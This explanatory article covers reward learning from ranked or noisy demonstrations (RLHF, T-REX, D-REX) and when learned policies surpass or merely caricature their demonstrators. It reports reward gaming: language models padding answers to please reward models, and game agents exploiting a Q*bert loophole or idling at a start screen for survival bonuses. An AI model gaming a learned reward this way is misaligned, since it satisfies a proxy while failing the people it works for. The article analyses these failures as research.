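# Caricature Risk in Rewards Learned from Demonstrations

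## What it means to learn a reward from examples and go past them

A computer system can learn its goal from examples of good behavior. People demonstrate the behavior or pick the better of two attempts. A program works out a scoring rule that accounts for those examples, and further training pushes the system to score as high as it can. Researchers use this method on simulated robots and video games, and developers use it to train chatbots. The resulting behavior can be better than anything in the examples, but it can also be a caricature, which exaggerates the outward traits of good examples without being any better than they were. Caricature risk is the chance of getting such an exaggeration when the designers hoped for an improvement.

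In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 comparisons in which people marked the better of two answers to a question. People preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, slightly more than chance. Yet the model's average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230, while the answers in the comparisons averaged 169. Its score under the scoring rule also rose, but only 2% of that gain remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

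The problem persisted in later models. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes it to annotators, who may mistake a long answer for a thorough one without noticing, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes another method for correcting it.

### Policies, rewards and features

A policy is a rule, usually a trained model, that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A reward is a number that scores behavior, and reinforcement learning is trial-and-error training that adjusts a policy to increase its reward. A feature is any measurable property of behavior, such as distance traveled or number of words.

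In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most of what people want from machines has no score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem that is missing only the reward. The situations and actions are known exactly, and so is the effect of each action, since each new token is added to the end of the text. Driving and acrobatics pose the same difficulty, because people can demonstrate them much more easily than they can write a formula for doing them well.

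The true reward is what the people concerned want. The inferred reward is a scoring function that a program learns from examples, and it only approximates the true reward.

### Why copying has a ceiling

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioral cloning treats the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation as correct and adjusts the policy to make those actions as probable as possible. The demonstrator is the person, program or other model that supplied the examples. Language model developers call this procedure supervised fine-tuning when the examples are prompts with good responses.

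Cloning has this ceiling because of its objective. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that cloning amounts to minimizing a measure of the gap between the demonstrator's probabilities and the policy's. That gap reaches zero when the policy matches the demonstrator exactly, including any bad habits, so a policy that did the task better than the demonstrator would do worse on this objective.

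In practice, a clone can perform much worse than its demonstrator. Sun and van der Schaar restate a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues about a clone that errs at a small rate ε in the situations the demonstrator visited, over a task of T steps. One mistake takes the clone somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no examples to follow, so it makes more mistakes. The best available upper bound on the number of mistakes grows with T²ε. If an expert can label the situations the clone itself encounters, the bound grows with Tε instead. For a 200-step task with one error per thousand steps, T²ε is 40 and Tε is 0.2. Zeng and colleagues report a newer analysis in which cloning still works well on long tasks, but it assumes that training finds the exact minimum of its objective, which isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

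The demonstrator's performance is only a rough ceiling for a clone. A clone that always takes the demonstrator's most frequent action will leave out occasional slips and may end up slightly better than the person it copied. But it cannot discover a way of doing the task that nothing in the demonstrations suggests.

### Why an inferred reward removes it

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behavior. Suppose someone records a robot's three attempts at walking, which cover 2, 4 and 6 meters, and ranks them in that order. Cloning the best attempt gives a robot that walks about 6 meters. A program that infers "farther is better" scores a 10-meter walk above all three recordings, even though nobody demonstrated one, and reinforcement learning can search for a policy that achieves it. Optimizing an inferred reward to get behavior outside the range of the demonstrations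 is called extrapolation.

Many inference methods lose this advantage. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that the usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. If the demonstrator was mediocre, such a reward rates mediocre behavior near the top of the scale, and the demonstrator's performance again limits the learner. A reward of zero everywhere also fits the demonstrations, because it makes any behavior optimal. A single ranked pair rules out that degenerate answer, since a zero reward cannot place one attempt above another. The ranking also indicates which direction is better, information that unranked demonstrations lack.

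Inferring a reward can also help when the demonstrations are good. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi and Astorga (2025) inferred a reward from an expert's written reasoning on mathematical, medical and general-knowledge questions. In most of the settings they considered, models trained on that reward outperformed models trained to copy the reasoning, which is easier than outperforming the expert.

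### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons are also easier to collect than demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar observe that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one. A company can also ask its users to choose between responses far more easily than it can ask them to write ideal ones.

The standard way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge will prefer item A to item B:

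P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two items. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden strength, the judge's choices reflect it with some noise, and r is the logarithm of that strength. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change the probabilities. The judge has a 50% chance of preferring A when the rewards are equal, 73% when r(A) is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2.

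A reward model is a neural network that computes r. Developers commonly build one by modifying a language model to output a single number, then training it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The WebGPT comparisons show how a trait like length can influence the learned reward. A reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would fit those data best by giving the longer answer a reward about 0.23 higher, which corresponds to winning 55.7% of the time. This advantage is small, but the formula does not distinguish an advantage people would endorse from one they would call an accident.

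Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these methods. Developers first clone demonstrations, then collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score. Zeng and colleagues report that models trained by cloning alone generally do worse than models trained with the whole sequence, partly because training on the reward can find good responses that the demonstrations did not contain. Sun and van der Schaar class RLHF as a form of inverse reinforcement learning because it recovers an objective from people's choices.

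During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It compares the policy with a reference model, normally the cloned model from which training started. The penalty is large if the policy gives the answers it writes much higher probability than the reference model did, and close to zero if its probabilities have hardly changed. A heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even when moving further away would raise its score. This is useful because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores are less reliable on text unlike any of them.

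### What makes something a caricature

"Caricature" needs a more precise definition than "overdone". In *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition*, Perkins (1975) defined a caricature, in drawings of faces, as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms." *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) quotes this definition and adapts it to text for a study of language models that imitate members of social groups.

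For Perkins, exaggeration is always relative to a norm, such as the average of a population. A drawing exaggerates a feature when the subject's true measurement lies between the norm and the measurement drawn. A strong chin can be drawn stronger, or a weak chin weaker. "Individuating" means that the norm must separate some members of the population from others. If a cartoonist lengthens every nose he draws, he exaggerates noses but caricatures nobody. A child's drawing of a monster labeled "teacher" is not a caricature either, because it keeps nothing of the teacher's actual face.

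Perkins did not require a caricature to be funny, ugly, or even a picture. A writer who exaggerates another writer's habits of style is producing one. A recognizable likeness is not enough to make something a caricature. Cheng and colleagues make this point about opinions. Groups differ in their opinions on some topics, so faithful imitations of those groups should differ too.

A program by Susan Brennan reduced the idea to arithmetic. Brennan (1982), in *Caricature Generator*, her master's thesis at MIT, took the notion of exaggeration from a norm from Perkins and applied it to line drawings on a computer. The version she published in 1985 represents a face by 37 lines based on 169 points, and its rule comes to this:

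new face = face + k × (face − average face)

Suppose a face has a nose of 6 centimeters where the average is 5, and a chin of 3 centimeters where the average is 4. With k at 0.5, the nose becomes 6.5 centimeters and the chin 2.5. With k at 0, the face is unchanged, and with k at −1, the rule returns the average face. Brennan put no upper limit on the exaggeration, and her thesis includes a drawing exaggerated so far that she labeled it "facelessness".

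Moderate exaggeration can make things easier to tell apart. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, found that people identified caricatures of familiar faces faster than accurate line drawings of them. A reward model that has learned to tell good answers from poor ones may likewise give its highest score to an answer that has more of the distinguishing traits than any good answer does. The parallel is limited because Brennan's rule exaggerates every difference by the same factor, while an optimizer can exaggerate whichever trait raises the score most.

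### Telling the two apart

The definition suggests a test for any policy that has gone past its demonstrator. The change is an improvement if the true reward has risen, however odd the behavior looks, and a caricature if the demonstrator's distinguishing traits have grown stronger but the true reward has not risen. A policy that breaks down into gibberish has failed and fits neither category.

If the walking robot from the earlier example also lifted its knees higher in the longer walks, a reward based on knee height would fit the ranking as well as one based on distance. Optimizing for distance might produce a robot that covers 10 meters with an ugly shuffle, which is an improvement if distance was the goal. Optimizing for knee height might produce one that marches on the spot.

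The test is harder to apply when nobody can measure the true reward directly. In the WebGPT experiment, language models acting as judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time. Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may themselves be biased toward length. If so, they share the reward model's bias, and this modest apparent gain doesn't establish that the longer answers were better.

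Even a truly good trait can turn into a caricature. Some traits, such as speed in a race, are always better in greater amounts, but others, such as length, politeness and caution, have a right amount. Examples may not show which kind of trait they contain. Suppose the best answer to a question is 250 words long, and every answer in the data has between 50 and 150 words. The longer answer wins every comparison, just as it would if longer were always better. A comparison in which a 600-word answer lost to a 250-word one would show the difference, but demonstrators who never overdo things do not provide one.

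Knowledge from outside the examples can fill part of this gap. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator if it starts with information about which features raise the reward and which lower it. The proof assumes that the reward rises or falls linearly with each feature. Length does not fit that assumption because more words help a 50-word answer and harm a 600-word one, so no one can specify in advance that length always raises or always lowers the reward.

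## How ranked demonstrations let an agent outdo its demonstrator

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, reach their guarantee of matching or beating the demonstrator by treating learning as a game against an imaginary opponent. The designers know which features are good and which are bad, but not how much weight each one carries in the true reward. The learner chooses a policy, and the opponent then chooses whichever weights make that policy look worst beside the demonstrator. The best margin the learner can secure is

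v* = max over ψ, min over w, of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ(E) ]

Here ψ is the learner's policy, w is the list of weights, and μ lists how much of each feature a policy collects on average. μ(E) is that list for the demonstrator. Bad features enter with a minus sign, so more of every feature is better. The margin is never negative, because the learner could always match μ(E). It is positive if some policy collects more of every feature than the demonstrator did. Such a policy is better whatever the weights are, so the learner doesn't need to discover them.

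Syed and Schapire tried this in a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, hitting 1.1 of them per second. An earlier algorithm, which matches the demonstrator's feature totals, also hit 1.1 per second. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove just as fast but hit 0.5 per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash. Their algorithm learned from this example to drive at medium speed with no collisions. It learned the same behavior with no demonstrator, so the improvement came entirely from what the designers had said about the features.

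If designers are unsure whether a feature is good, Syed and Schapire advise listing it twice, once as good and once as bad. But if designers do this for every feature, the opponent can punish any departure from the demonstrator, so the margin falls to zero and the learner goes back to mimicry.

### Learning the direction from a ranking

A ranking can supply the missing signs, which show whether each feature is good or bad. Brown and colleagues used this idea in their 2019 method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). T-REX doesn't need a list of features, because its neural network learns them from the raw images of a video game or the joint positions of a simulated robot.

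The method starts with a handful of recordings, ranked from worst to best. The program picks two recordings, cuts a short clip of equal length from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked recording as the better one. A network with adjustable parameters θ gives a reward r(s) to each situation s, and a clip's score R is the sum of those rewards. Training then minimizes this loss over all the clip pairs:

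L(θ) = − Σ log [ exp(R(better)) / ( exp(R(better)) + exp(R(worse)) ) ]

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability from the previous section, applied to clips. If the better clip scores 5 and the worse one 3, the correct label has a probability of 88% and the loss for that pair is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 2.13. Training then adjusts θ to raise the better clip's score and lower the worse one's. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

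Cutting recordings into clips turns a few of them into a large training set. Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, but for most games Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of clips, with each clip 50 to 100 observations long. The labels are noisy because a good game can have dull stretches and a bad game can have lucky ones. To reduce the noise, they never started the clip from the better game earlier than the clip from the worse one. This prevented the program from matching the end of a poor game against the opening of a good one, and also encouraged the network to give higher rewards later in a game.

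The network can extrapolate because it scores individual moments rather than whole performances. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, a network that has learned to reward screens with fewer bricks can score a nearly empty screen higher than any screen in its training data. A policy that reaches such screens and stays alive will collect more reward than any demonstration.

### What T-REX achieved

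Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. The demonstrator was a program saved at twelve points early in its training, so the demonstrations ranged from very poor to mediocre. The researchers ranked them by true game score but blacked out the score and the number of remaining lives on the screen, so the network could not read the ranking from them. The final policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Each result is the average score over 30 plays from the best of three training runs, so it somewhat overstates the method's typical performance.

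In five of the games, the learned reward also tracked the true score well when play was much better than the demonstrations. The table lists the scores for these five games, along with the results when paid online workers ranked the demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | Accuracy of workers' rankings | T-REX, ranked by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
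| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX scored zero on Hero. It won on Pong and Q*bert, but its learned rewards matched the true scores less closely in those games. A cloning method trained on the same recordings did worse than the average demonstration in every game.

The workers watched two videos side by side and chose the better performance. Six people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the majority answer, dropping ties and pairs where most people were unsure. Brown and colleagues report that these answers were between 63% and 88% accurate, though their detailed figures show 58.6% for the racing game Enduro, where T-REX failed completely. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Accuracy alone does not explain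 which five, since T-REX succeeded at Beam Rider with more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order. In a separate test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the researchers deliberately scrambled the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

T-REX can also work without anyone judging quality. For three simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ranked recordings of a program learning to move in the order they were made, assuming that later attempts are usually better. With seven of the eight sets of demonstrations, the trained robot traveled farther than in the best demonstration, the same number as with true rankings. In the best demonstration from one set, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, covered 90 units of distance. After training, it covered 155 units with the time-ordered ranking and 143 with the true ranking. The exception was the better set for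 Ant, a four-legged robot, which covered 55 units in the best demonstration but only 7 after training with true rankings and 1 with time-ordered ones.

The worst HalfCheetah demonstrations show a robot crawling. A policy trained on them also crawled, but it covered 47 units, while the best of them covered 13. By the test in the previous section this is an improvement, because the goal was distance and distance rose, although speeding up the demonstrator's odd gait looks like a caricature. The policy still fell far short of the 199 units reached by a program trained on the true reward, so T-REX had improved the crawl without learning the better gait, running. Given better demonstrations, T-REX learned a nearly optimal gait.

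The demonstrators in all these tests were programs, but Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human recording in three of five games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 against 4,210. It failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pacman, which require a player to navigate a maze while balancing several aims.

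### Making a ranking out of noise

Demonstrations often come without a ranking or are too similar to rank. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which produces its own bad examples. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs that policy many times, replacing some fraction of its actions with random ones. It ranks the runs by how much noise they contained, with the cleanest at the top and the fully random ones at the bottom. The remaining steps are the same as in T-REX.

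The noisy runs reveal the signs that Syed and Schapire had to assume. A feature that becomes rarer as noise increases is probably good, and one that becomes more common is probably bad. A feature whose frequency doesn't change with noise probably doesn't affect the reward.

All this depends on noise making the policy worse. Brown and colleagues give a simple argument that it should. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β, and a random action replaces its choice with probability ε. If there are many possible actions, a random one is almost never the best, so the share of poor actions is about

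1 − β(1 − ε)

With β at 0.6, the clone chooses poorly 40% of the time without noise, 70% when half its actions are random, and 100% when all of them are. The argument assumes that choices are independent and that every poor choice counts equally, which isn't true of real tasks. But on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, measured performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of these nine tasks, all but Pong. Scores rose from 59 to 95 in Breakout, from 134 to 248 in Enduro, and from 2,216 to 7,220 in Beam Rider. In HalfCheetah, with a single demonstration, the return rose from 188 to 973. The largest gain in the games, on Q*bert, came from exploiting a known loophole. These results are again the best of three training runs, and the Hopper result varied so much between trials that its average is a poor guide to a typical trial.

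Brown and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that D-REX had only learned to reward survival, since most Atari scores rise the longer a player lasts. They trained policies rewarded with one point for every moment they stayed in the game. D-REX outscored these policies in every game except Pong. The survival policies scored nothing on Enduro and one point on Seaquest, where a player can last indefinitely by doing nothing. But they scored 5,584 on Beam Rider, far above the best demonstration, and also beat the best demonstration on Breakout. In some games, therefore, outscoring the demonstrator is weak evidence that a program has learned what the demonstrator was trying to do.

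D-REX also needed a little knowledge about the task that the original demonstrations did not contain. Without it, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies collected it by remaining at the start screen. To prevent this, the researchers added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last, which is a safe assumption in these games.

### How much worse does noise make it?

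D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that this throws away how far apart the levels are. They prove that with three runs at increasing noise, minimizing the D-REX loss puts the middle run's reward exactly halfway between the other two:

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% therefore produce the same rewards as levels of 0%, 1% and 100%. In the second case, a run with one random action in a hundred gets a reward halfway between those of a clean run and a fully random one, though it may be almost as good as the clean run.

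Chen and colleagues then measured how noise affects well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. As noise increased, performance typically fell along an S-shaped curve, with the steepest drop at a different point in each task. A sigmoid, the standard formula for such a curve, accounted for 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under the D-REX assumption.

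Their remedy is to estimate this curve and train the reward to match it. The program first applies an existing inverse reinforcement learning method to the demonstrations, which gives it a rough reward and a policy. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, and the other four numbers set the curve's height, steepness and position. The program then trains a new reward network so that the total reward of each run equals σ at that run's noise level. If the curve is flat near zero noise, a run with 1% noise now gets nearly the same reward as a clean one. The researchers also added noise while learning the rough reward, because otherwise it would be least reliable on the noisy runs it was used to score.

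On three simulated robots, the final policies earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the average return of the demonstrations, while D-REX earned 1.4 to 1.9 times. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained five reward functions and kept the one that agreed best with the true reward. Someone who needed to infer a reward could not make that choice, because it requires knowing the true reward, so these figures show the methods at their best.

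The same team taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five human demonstrations. Measured over ten successful strokes, the robot returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrator and with more spin, but only 75% of its strokes succeeded. Whether the robot played better than its teacher depends on how heavily misses count, which speed and spin don't measure.

D-REX's results stand despite this objection. A correct ranking is often enough to show the direction of improvement, and D-REX did outdo its demonstrators in Chen and colleagues' own tests. A more basic problem is that noise may be a poor substitute for human failure. In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that the damage from a random action depends on whether it comes at a critical moment, and that random actions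 produce only some kinds of bad performance. Random steering, for example, would rarely reproduce the error of a driver who brakes too late at every corner. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) likewise warns that performance may not decline steadily with noise in more complex tasks.

### When extrapolation is certain to succeed

The D-REX paper also contains a theorem about when a learned policy must beat its demonstrator. It concerns the return J, the total true reward a policy collects over time. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its full value. The learned policy is sure to beat the average demonstration if

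J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the return the demonstrations lose compared with the best possible policy. On the right, ε(s) is the error in the inferred reward in situation s, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute value of that error in any situation. The other term, ε_Φ, is the largest gap between the learned policy's total for a feature and the best policy's total for the same feature. The theorem assumes that the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, though the features can be as complicated as the internal activity of a neural network.

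In words, the demonstrator's shortfall must exceed the optimization error plus the accumulated error in the reward. Calling ε_Φ an optimization error is a slight simplification. In the proof, it bounds how far the learned policy's inferred reward can fall below the best policy's. A policy that maximizes the inferred reward has no such gap, so the term can be dropped for a perfect optimizer.

The last term contains a 2 because, at every step, the inferred reward may underrate the best policy by ‖ε‖∞ and overrate the learned one by the same amount. Adding up the discounted steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If the reward is off by at most 0.01 per step, the term is therefore 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2 units of return.

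How serious this is depends on the demonstrator. Suppose the true reward is at most 1 per step and a perfect policy collects 100 units. If the demonstrator averages 60, the shortfall is 40, and the guarantee holds for any reward error below 0.2 per step, provided the optimizer succeeds. If the demonstrator averages 99, the shortfall is 1, and the error must stay below 0.005. An expert is thus much harder to surpass with certainty than a beginner, and an inferred reward that is good enough to improve on the beginner may lead to worse behavior than the expert's. The experiments also measure success against the best demonstration. To guarantee that the agent beats it, its return has to replace the average on the left side, which allows even less reward error.

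T-REX and D-REX succeeded mostly at the easy end of this range, since the researchers deliberately chose weak demonstrators. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, whose demonstrations were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. That method surpassed its best demonstration in only three of nine games, despite using 3,400 comparisons. The result fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because the 2018 method also favored the demonstrator's actions during training.

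The theorem uses the reward's largest error in any situation, including those that no demonstrator reached. A reward could be accurate to within 0.001 on every recorded moment and wrong by 0.5 in one unrecorded situation. The theorem's error term would then be 100 units, the entire return of a perfect policy in the example. Nobody can measure the largest error from the demonstrations, and a policy that goes beyond them is likely to visit the situations where the reward is most wrong. *Imitating the Imperfect* raises the same concern about T-REX and D-REX, which fix the reward before reinforcement learning begins. Its own method keeps updating the scoring model with data that the policy collects during training.

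More rankings can help, but how much depends on which runs they compare. Brown and colleagues show in the D-REX paper that, for rewards built from weighted features, each randomly chosen comparison eliminates about half of the remaining incorrect weightings. Ten such comparisons would leave about one in a thousand. But neither method gets random comparisons. D-REX always compares a steadier run with a more erratic one, so later comparisons may rule out little that the first ten did not.

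The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and a policy can beat its demonstrator without meeting it. For example, if an inferred reward were 0.5 too high in every situation, the theorem's allowance for error would again be 100 units. But in a task that never ends, this reward would rank all policies correctly, because every policy's total reward would rise by the same amount. Real errors can also occur in situations the learned policy never reaches.

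Failing the condition can also cause serious errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a single-decision task and a set of rankings for which every reward that minimizes the T-REX loss is badly wrong about the optimal choice. The example also applies to D-REX, which uses the same loss. Fitting a ranking as well as possible therefore does not guarantee success, though a constructed example does not show how often such failures occur in practice.

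### Robots that outdo their operators

The theorem favors demonstrators who know what to do but cannot do it well, and robots often have such teachers. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied people who steer a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. Their demonstrations reach the goal, but slowly and in separate segments, while the arm could move smoothly along all axes at once.

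Li and colleagues' method infers a reward for progress and ignores the demonstrator's actions. It gives each recorded situation a higher value the fewer steps the demonstrator had left to reach the goal, and it rewards the robot for moving to situations of higher value. Earlier versions of this idea gave a value of zero to any situation the demonstrator had not visited, which discouraged shortcuts. Their method instead fills in the missing values along the robot's own path. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route 40 steps from the goal and rejoins it six moves later, 10 steps from the goal. The method spreads those 30 steps of progress evenly over the six moves, so each move counts as five of the demonstrator's steps.

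On a real robot arm picking up an object, the resulting policy took 12 seconds, while a clone of the demonstrations took 100. The noise-based method of Chen and colleagues failed to learn a successful policy from such constrained demonstrations. The new method needs a task with a clear goal state and assumes that reaching it sooner is better. As in Syed and Schapire's approach, the designers supply the direction of improvement. That makes the extrapolation safer, but the method would not help with a task like writing a good answer, which has no goal state.

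*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applied comparisons to a much larger collection of data, training a reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. The model learns to estimate progress in each frame of a successful demonstration and to pick the better of two recordings. No person has to label the pairs, because the program matches a success with a failure, the right task with the wrong one, or a normal video with one that runs partly backward. The partly reversed videos serve a similar purpose to D-REX's noise, but they imitate a specific failure, in which a robot undoes its own work. The researchers also cut every clip to the same number of frames so the model could not use length as a sign of quality.

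Reinforcement learning with this reward raised a robot arm's success rate on one task from 20% with its starting policy to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while the strongest competing reward model reached 55%. Adding failed recordings to the training data also made the reward model better at ranking attempts it had not seen before. But Liang and colleagues do not show that the robot surpassed the human demonstrators. The reward isn't designed for that, since its progress scale runs from 0 to 1 and a successful human demonstration already ends at 1.

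## How a mere correlate gets into the inferred reward

A reward model can learn from any trait that separates the better examples from the worse ones, whether or not that trait made them better. Knee height was such a trait in the earlier walking robot example, and motor noise could be another.

### Why many rewards fit the same examples

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of distance and noise, and the robot made one unit of noise per meter in every recording. A 6-meter walk then earns

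w₁ × 6 + w₂ × 6

Only the sum of the two weights affects this total. Weights of 2 and 0 give every recording the same reward as weights of 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. These weights give different rewards only when the amount of noise doesn't match the distance traveled, as when a robot rattles while standing still.

*CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar example about copying actions. A robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. Infinitely many weightings of the robot's observations reproduce the demonstrated actions. A robot that tracks the bowl does as well as one that tracks the cup until someone moves the bowl.

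Training can favor the correlate. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. Weights of 2 and 0 give a penalty of 4, while weights of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2. The penalty therefore pushes the model to weight distance and noise equally.

Collecting more examples of the same kind does not solve this. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data, and they analyze this ambiguity for both demonstrations and comparisons. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best.

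Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless in a task that never ends. But in a video game that ends when the player dies, a positive constant rewards survival for its own sake. T-REX cannot determine from its training data whether such a bonus belongs in the reward, because it compares clips of equal length. A bonus of 0.01 per step raises both clips' totals equally, so the training loss stays the same.

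### Goals and mistakes look alike

When demonstrations have no ranking, a program must also work out which parts of the behavior the demonstrator intended. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R combined with a planner p. The planner is whatever turns goals into actions, including the person's biases and blunders. Together they produce the policy π that an observer sees:

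p(R) = π

Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π regardless of the reward always meets this condition.

A chess player who loses her queen in most games may want to win but play badly, may want to lose her queen and do it skillfully, or may have no goal and move out of habit. All three explanations predict the same moves. Watching more games would not help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict every move. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the more familiar ambiguity about an optimal demonstrator's reward, which an observer can resolve by watching the demonstrator in enough different environments.

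An obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are close to the minimum length:

- The planner ignores the reward, which is zero everywhere.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact did.
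- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person did.

Each of these explanations requires little more than a description of the behavior. A sensible explanation must also specify how strongly each bias affects this person, so it is probably longer. We cannot even use simplicity to determine whether a person seeks something or avoids it, because reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same behavior, with a description of about the same length.

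The theorem is secure, but the claim about simplicity is less so because it depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer mostly qualitative support for their conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. They still think goals can be inferred, since people often agree about what other people want. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about goals and rationality, which observation alone cannot supply.

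Many inference methods assume that the demonstrator is nearly rational and makes random errors. This works for slips, which cancel out over many examples, but if the demonstrator repeats a mistake, these methods will treat it as something the demonstrator wanted.

### What a ranking rules out

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues cite this impossibility result and offer rankings as a source of the missing information. For rewards made of weighted features, they define ambiguity G as the volume of the set of weightings that fit the data. Their Proposition 2 compares a complete ranking of policies with knowledge of the best policy alone:

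G(complete ranking) ≤ G(best policy)

The proposition holds because a complete ranking implies that the best policy beats all the others, and adds comparisons among the rest. Each added comparison either removes some weightings or leaves the set unchanged. Because the proposition allows equality, it does not guarantee that a ranking reduces the ambiguity.

Each comparison halves the incorrect weightings, as described in the previous section, only if the comparisons are drawn at random. The noisy robot shows why this condition matters. Whenever a longer, noisier walk beats a shorter, quieter one, the comparison requires only that w₁ + w₂ be positive. The first such comparison eliminates half of all weightings, and a thousand more would eliminate none. A single comparison in which a long, quiet walk beat a short, noisy one would eliminate some of the weightings that remain.

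Rankings also depend on assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a judge usually picks the option with the higher true reward, and D-REX assumes that random actions make behavior worse. These assumptions rule out absurd possibilities, such as a judge who always picks what she dislikes, but they do not correct for a judge who errs in the same direction every time. For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length and style as traits that can raise a reward model's score without affecting the true reward.

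### Pong, Hero and Q*bert

In many video games, the most obvious correlate of good play is survival, because better players tend to last longer. This is clear in Pong, where the first player to reach 21 points wins and the game score is the player's points minus the opponent's. Every Pong demonstration given to T-REX was a loss, the best by 6 points. A player who loses by 15 has played 27 points, while one who loses by 6 has played 36. Among losing games, a better score always means more points played, so a reward for long games fits the ranking as well as a reward for winning.

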